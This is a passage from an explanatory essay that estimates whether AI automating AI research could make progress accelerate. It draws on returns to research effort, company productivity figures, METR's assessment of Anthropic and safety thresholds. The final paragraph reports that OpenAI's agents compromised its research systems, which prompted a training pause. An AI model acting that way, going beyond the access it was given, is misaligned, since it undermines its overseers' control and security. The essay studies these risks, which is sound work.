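and takes about 76% as long as the doubling before it. For progress to become ten times as fast, efficiency has to double log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, times. Software improvements alone now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so nine doublings would take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Without acceleration, the same nine doublings would take about 40 months.

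The λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other far more than they got in each other's way. The evidence on duplication suggests the opposite, and the rough figure for teams of AI agents was 0.4. The value of λ affects the speed of an explosion. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.4, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

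The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. But it may underestimate progress in one way, because it starts from today's pace, and a company that replaced thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones would probably start much faster.

The true r could be higher or lower than estimated for several other reasons. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a subfield. If the number of contributors from neighboring fields grew faster, they underestimated the growth in effort, and the true r is lower. They measured progress by training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how much compute a finished model needs. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them could raise r. Big gains in ability could also make r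 higher if one brilliant AI researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can.

### Progress that depended on growing computers

The most serious problem is that computing power grew throughout the period, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from software alone. The compute used to train leading models has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Some of the gain from better software therefore appears only when a company also has more compute.

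Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and T training compute, and suppose

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing. Researchers would see steady returns to better algorithms as long as companies kept buying more chips, but those returns would disappear soon after T stopped growing.

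Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that companies had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. If so, r would fall less than the extreme example implies. Historical data cannot show how much less, because no leading company has spent years trying to progress on a fixed stock of chips.

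### The 15% test

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that uses the ability of current systems. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three terms is above 1:

returns to research effort × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better software

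By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year. Research staff and computing power have also roughly tripled each year, so efficiency has grown about in proportion to research inputs, which puts the returns to research at about 1.

The third term is about 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. Cunningham and colleagues derive the term's value from how scores rise with training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency raises scores as much as doubling compute. Gundlach's findings make that assumption doubtful.

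They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

To pass the test, one more index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the company would pass if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

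To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

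4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, so the loop would have to be almost twice as strong to sustain an acceleration.

The comparison of 9% with 15% is less certain than it looks, because the threshold depends heavily on how fast software has improved. The results below use other published estimates of that rate and keep the other numbers the same.

| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research effort | Required gain per index point |
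|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (main training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (main training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (main training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all parts of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all parts of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a gain of 9% a point would already be enough.

The 9% is also uncertain. It is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures the abilities of AI systems, people reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would be about 4% per point. Research needs compute as well as people, so making the staff four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold.

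But an average over 16 points can hide a rapid recent increase. If the first 8 points made staff only 30% more productive, the next 8 must have made them about three times as productive. That is roughly 14% a point, which is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising.

A second way to estimate the middle term gives a less favorable result. An older study implies that making a model one point better is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. To pass the test, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers if the figure is 30%, and all of it if the figure is 15%. Companies have not published this share. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but it has not said what the starting share was.

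More copies of an AI agent may not help much for long. METR researchers had AI agents speed up the training of the small language model NanoGPT and compared the cost with that of human work. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in labor. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and a colleague suggest that the agents quickly use up the easy improvements and cannot find the harder ones.

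### What the companies measure

AI companies publish much more about how their staff use AI than about its effect on progress. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code, not quality.

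The share of code written by AI can be especially misleading. If engineers used to spend a third of their time writing code, a system that wrote all of it instantly would make them only 1.5 times as fast. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have spent four years of an engineer's time on them.

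The share of work that AI does by itself is more informative. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If that work used to take up 26% of people's time, handing it to AI would let them do about 35% more of their other work.

OpenAI's staff have also handed much more of their work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

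A day of agent time is worth less than a day of a researcher's time, though. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power than before. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures.

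AI does best when somebody else has set a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would speed up by far less than 52-fold.

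Claude agents have also carried out a longer project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two people closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

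It is much less clear how good AI is at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But it is fairly easy to improve on a choice that turned out badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

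Evidence from outside these companies is mixed too. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. Workshop standards can be lower than those for the main program. In one study, expert reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, but a team that had AI attempt four whole research projects found weaknesses in its judgment and execution.

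### From more output to faster progress

Even if AI makes researchers four times as fast, AI progress will speed up by less, because researchers still have to wait for chips and experiments. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40-fold, before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate and guesses that a fivefold speed-up in labor would be enough. It also interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eightfold.

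To compare these figures, suppose that progress rises by the same percentage for every 1% increase in the speed of labor.

| Speed-up in labor needed to double progress | Progress if labor becomes 4 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 5-fold (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times as fast |
| 8-fold (AI Futures Project's model) | 1.6 times as fast |
| 40-fold (Anthropic) | 1.3 times as fast |

The fourfold gain is self-reported. Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was four times as much. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

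Anthropic has also found that new bottlenecks appear when AI speeds up part of the work. Its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. An AI reviewer helps, and Anthropic estimates it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. Employees also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

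Measuring the speed of progress directly is better than inferring it from how busy people are. METR tried to do this over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, using Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

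According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

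The twofold figure is far from certain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

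If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast, which matches Redwood Research's row in the table. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, the lower estimate, the same share would mean AI alone has made it about 1.3 times as fast, which matches Anthropic's row. METR's result therefore cannot settle the disagreement between Redwood and Anthropic, but it does make it fairly likely that AI is speeding up the company's progress by more than a few percent.

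Under Anthropic's safety rules, such an acceleration is a warning sign. The company's threshold is met if progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Before going public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The threshold refers to overall ability, so her conclusion is reasonable if the speed-up extends beyond well-specified tasks, but METR's evidence for messier work is weak.

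In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. METR also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Speed and self-amplification

Doubling the speed of AI research could still be a one-off gain, like cutting researchers' paperwork. Whether an explosion follows depends on how much each new improvement adds to that speed.

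METR's result is hard to interpret by that standard. A 1.8-fold gain spread evenly over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is less than 4% a point, far below the 15% threshold. But if the last four points had produced the whole gain, each would have added about 15%. The true figure is probably above the average, because METR found that AI became the main cause only recently, but the published data are not detailed enough to show by how much.

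Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the same distinction with a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic:

R = (fraction of the gain that reaches the next system × gain in research productivity) / increase in difficulty

Suppose an improvement could make researchers 12% more productive, but only half of that gain carries through testing, review and training to the next system. If the improvement also makes further progress 8% harder, R is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75, and the improvement's effect shrinks with each cycle. If three-quarters of the gain carried through, R would be 1.125 and the effect would grow.

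In this model, extra staff or chips can speed up progress without changing R. A company with R below 1 could therefore progress very quickly, while one with R slightly above 1 might show no obvious acceleration at first. Burtsev concludes that a steep benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. To detect self-amplification, a company would have to measure R over several generations of models.

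Measuring the feedback loop at one company may understate its strength across the industry. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of a further improvement through that company's own research, and to another 0.4 at its competitor through published papers, departing employees or shared tools. Neither company would accelerate alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore both be below the threshold of 1 while the industry is above it.

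Generation time still limits how fast the effect of an improvement can grow. If R is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, the effect can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers the company has.

### What forecasters expect

Before the latest measurements, most forecasters thought a large acceleration was unlikely. In August 2025, METR asked two groups about effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

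Part of the case for short forecasts is that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. According to Chan and colleagues, the length that AI can handle used to double every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take a person several months. But success on such tests does not always carry over to real work. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

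Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Nobody has measured whether it will, which is the main gap in the evidence. If progress stayed twice as fast as before, the next two years would bring four years' worth at the old pace. If its speed also kept doubling every year, they would bring almost nine. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, which makes the second case more plausible, but its evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers.

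Companies can also slow the loop on purpose. In July 2026, after finding that its agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Computing power for the same kind of training on Astra-class models fell by another 59% in a week, but researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models.
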